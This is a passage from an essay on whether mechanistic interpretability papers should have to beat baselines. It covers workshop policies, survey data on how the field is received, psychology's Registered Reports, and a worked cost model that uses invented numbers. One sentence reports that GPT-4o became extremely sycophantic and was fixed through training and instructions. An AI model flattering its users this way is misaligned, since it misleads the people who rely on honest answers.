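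Workshops welcome exploratory work more openly. The call for the 2024 ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop listed exploratory analysis as its own topic and described it as qualitative and inspired by biology. The list mentioned fair comparison with baselines only under applications. The organisers, who included Neel Nanda, also asked how to keep exploratory work rigorous and what mistakes earlier researchers had made. They accepted 93 papers.

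Later workshops took up the disagreement. In 2025 the Actionable Interpretability Workshop asked for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, but also invited papers that questioned whether interpretability should aim to be actionable. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), proposed a programme to encourage debate between pragmatic and ambitious researchers. The organisers' announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026), invited work at any stage.

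These workshops do not formally publish papers, so acceptance probably does less for a career than a conference paper would. Some of this difference is deliberate, because ICML wants workshops to lean more towards new ideas and open problems than the main conference does. A student can therefore find an audience for a first observation fairly easily, but a reviewer may still ask for a baseline if the student submits the same work to the main conference.

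### How colleagues receive the work

Much of the pressure may come from colleagues' opinions rather than from rules. Potts describes sceptics who regard AI as engineering, where results matter more than understanding, and others who say that interpretability has not improved models. Potts answers the second group with two examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found a record-setting image classifier by using a new method for looking inside such models. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to the usual language model architecture.

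Potts concedes more on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a set of activations to find the cause.

Potts wants the field to remain "creative, chaotic" and is glad that the thrill of discovery often takes precedence over practical applications. But Potts also advises researchers to produce more concrete improvements to models, partly so that they face less scepticism and recruit more talented colleagues. This is close to the incentive that worries yogesh, but Potts considers it a sensible strategy. Potts's essay gives no example of a paper that reviewers rejected for lacking a baseline, so it is evidence of social pressure but not of any work that pressure has prevented.

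*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) covers an earlier period and examines interpretability and analysis papers, a broad category that includes work on models' behaviour as well as their internals. At ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, the number of these papers grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track it compared. A random 2023 paper of this kind had a 57.1% chance of being cited more often than a random machine translation paper. Most of the citations came from outside the subfield.

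They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis. All but five respondents considered the work important, and 60% of the outsiders said it gave them research ideas. People who worked in the subfield rated its contribution to progress lower than outsiders did. Of the answers about what was missing, 25% mentioned a unified, big-picture understanding. The next most common complaints were that the work was not useful in practice, did not improve models and did not lead to action. Some respondents rejected the idea of measuring impact at all, including one who wrote that it was enough for them that the work was "cool".

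These results make it unlikely that interpretability as a whole was struggling to get published or noticed, but they reveal little about exploratory work in particular. Mosbach and colleagues counted only accepted papers, so any descriptive papers that reviewers rejected are missing. Their data also ends before the large SAE comparisons and Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their survey may have attracted people who already liked the subject.

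The same study has some evidence that other researchers use this kind of work. Mosbach and colleagues looked at papers from outside the subfield that drew heavily on its ten most-cited papers, and over 33% of them proposed new methods. Some of those methods built on datasets for measuring bias rather than on descriptions of networks. And 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield were not strongly influenced by any interpretability or analysis work, which helps explain why sceptics remain unconvinced.

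Exploratory work has continued at major companies since the argument about baselines became prominent. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons, even though neurons usually made worse detectors than trained classifiers. Barez and colleagues' survey of the field, from the same month, lists ambitious interpretability as one of six current research orientations, alongside pragmatic interpretability.

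However, a company can publish on its own website without peer review, and it pays its researchers whether or not a conference accepts their papers. Doctoral students and small grant-funded groups have less freedom. The companies' output shows that enthusiasm for baselines has not ended exploratory research, but we can learn little from it about how a requirement would affect people who depend on reviewers.

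### What happened when psychology journals changed their rules

Psychologists have better data on how a publication rule affects what gets published. Journals normally decide whether to accept a paper after seeing its results, and they tend to favour results that support the hypothesis. For a Registered Report, the journal decides based on the research question and methods, before anybody knows the results.

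Scheel and colleagues compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. They consider less selective reporting a plausible reason, though researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers and also found that Registered Reports supported fewer of their hypotheses.

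A strict baseline requirement would resemble the ordinary system more than the reform, because publication would depend on a positive result. If interpretability conferences accepted only methods that beat a baseline, some published methods would be real improvements, but others would have beaten only a weak baseline. Methods that failed would go unpublished, so researchers would find it harder to learn which methods don't work.

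Preregistration has had less consistent effects. Researchers post a plan before they begin, but the journal still decides whether to publish after seeing the results. Some comparisons found fewer positive results among preregistered studies, while at least one found no clear difference. The timing of the journal's decision may therefore matter more than having a plan.

Registered Reports also place strict demands on a study's methods. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a test of whether they discourage creativity, in which Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. The reviewers rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. O'Mahony notes as a weakness that just over half of the reviewers correctly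 identified which papers were Registered Reports. Reviewers who already believed in the format also rated it slightly more favourably.

This evidence is mildly reassuring about control comparisons, which, like Registered Reports, place demands on method. It is less informative about task baselines, because a Registered Report does not have to beat a rival method. It also can't show which ideas researchers gave up before writing a paper. Registered Reports are also voluntary. More than 300 journals had adopted the format as an option by late 2021, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, so people with exploratory projects could still submit ordinary papers.

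Supporters of the reform also allowed for exploration. *Promoting and supporting credibility in neuroscience*, from a journal that encourages Registered Reports, says the journal does not want to discourage exploratory research, only its presentation as confirmatory. It cites the neuroscientist David Hubel, who later described his Nobel-winning work with Torsten Wiesel as largely a "huge fishing trip". Dirnagl (2020), in *Preregistration of exploratory research*, argues that preregistration would need only slight changes to also suit discovery research.

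Changing a journal's rules does not change everyone's incentives, though. O'Mahony found that papers with more positive findings had more citations, among both Registered Reports and ordinary papers. If the same holds in interpretability, a descriptive paper could pass review and still attract less attention than one presenting a tool that beats the baselines.

### What an early test costs and saves

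No one has measured how many good projects a baseline requirement would stop, so the best available substitute is a model, again with invented numbers, that extends the earlier example of a two-week check. Suppose researchers could pursue 100 lines of research, of which 5 would eventually succeed. Each line takes 1 unit of effort up to an early test against a task baseline and another 9 units after it.

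Without the test, researchers finish all 100 lines for 1,000 units, so each success costs 200. With the test, let s be the share of eventual successes that pass and f the share of the other lines that pass. Then

cost per success = (100 + 9 × (5s + 95f)) / 5s

Suppose the test passes 40% of the lines that would eventually succeed and 10% of the rest. Reaching the test takes 100 units. Two eventual successes and an average of 9.5 other lines then continue, which takes another 103.5 units. The total is 203.5 units for two successes, or about 102 each. The test nearly halves the units needed per success, but it also stops three of the five lines that would have succeeded.

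| Early test | Successes that pass | Other lines that pass | Successes kept, out of 5 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 100% | 5 | 200 |
| Strict and informative | 40% | 10% | 2 | 102 |
| More lenient, still informative | 80% | 30% | 4 | 98 |
| Strict and uninformative | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 380 |
| Easy baselines that tell researchers nothing | 40% | 40% | 2 | 230 |

Like the two-week check, the strict test reduces the effort spent per success only if it predicts later success. If 10% of the unsuccessful lines pass, the test leaves that effort unchanged when about 19% of the eventual successes pass, so successes must be nearly twice as likely to pass as failures. Even a test that stopped every unsuccessful line would increase the effort per success if fewer than about 10.5% of the eventual successes passed.

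A stricter test isn't necessarily better. With these numbers, the more lenient test uses slightly fewer resources per success than the strict one and keeps twice as many successes. If researchers learned to choose baselines that are easy to beat, the requirement could stop good and bad lines of research equally often, and each success would then take more resources than with no test at all (last row).

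How much the lost successes matter depends on how many good ideas researchers have. If they have plenty, they can use the units saved by the strict test to try new lines, and 1,000 units will produce nearly ten successes instead of five. But that requires about 490 lines to try. If there are only 100, the strict test leaves researchers with two successes and about 800 unused units. Dropping the test would recover the other three successes for about 266 units each, which would be well worth it if one of them were as important as the discovery of cells.

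The test also saves less when the later work requires few resources. If finishing a line of research took 1 further unit instead of 9, each success would take 40 units without a test and about 56 with the strict one. Many experiments on small open models require similarly little further work, so researchers may do better to finish them without screening. An early test is easier to justify before training SAEs on a large model.

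Nobody knows the real values of s and f for interpretability. SAEs would probably have failed an early probing test, yet they later proved helpful for discovery. But one method is not enough to estimate either number.

The model applies to a funder or team leader deciding whether to continue a project. A conference reviewer usually sees a project after the researchers have spent all 10 units, so rejecting the paper for lack of a baseline saves none of that effort. Rejection may stop others from pursuing a poor idea, but it may also lead them to repeat the work because they never heard about it.
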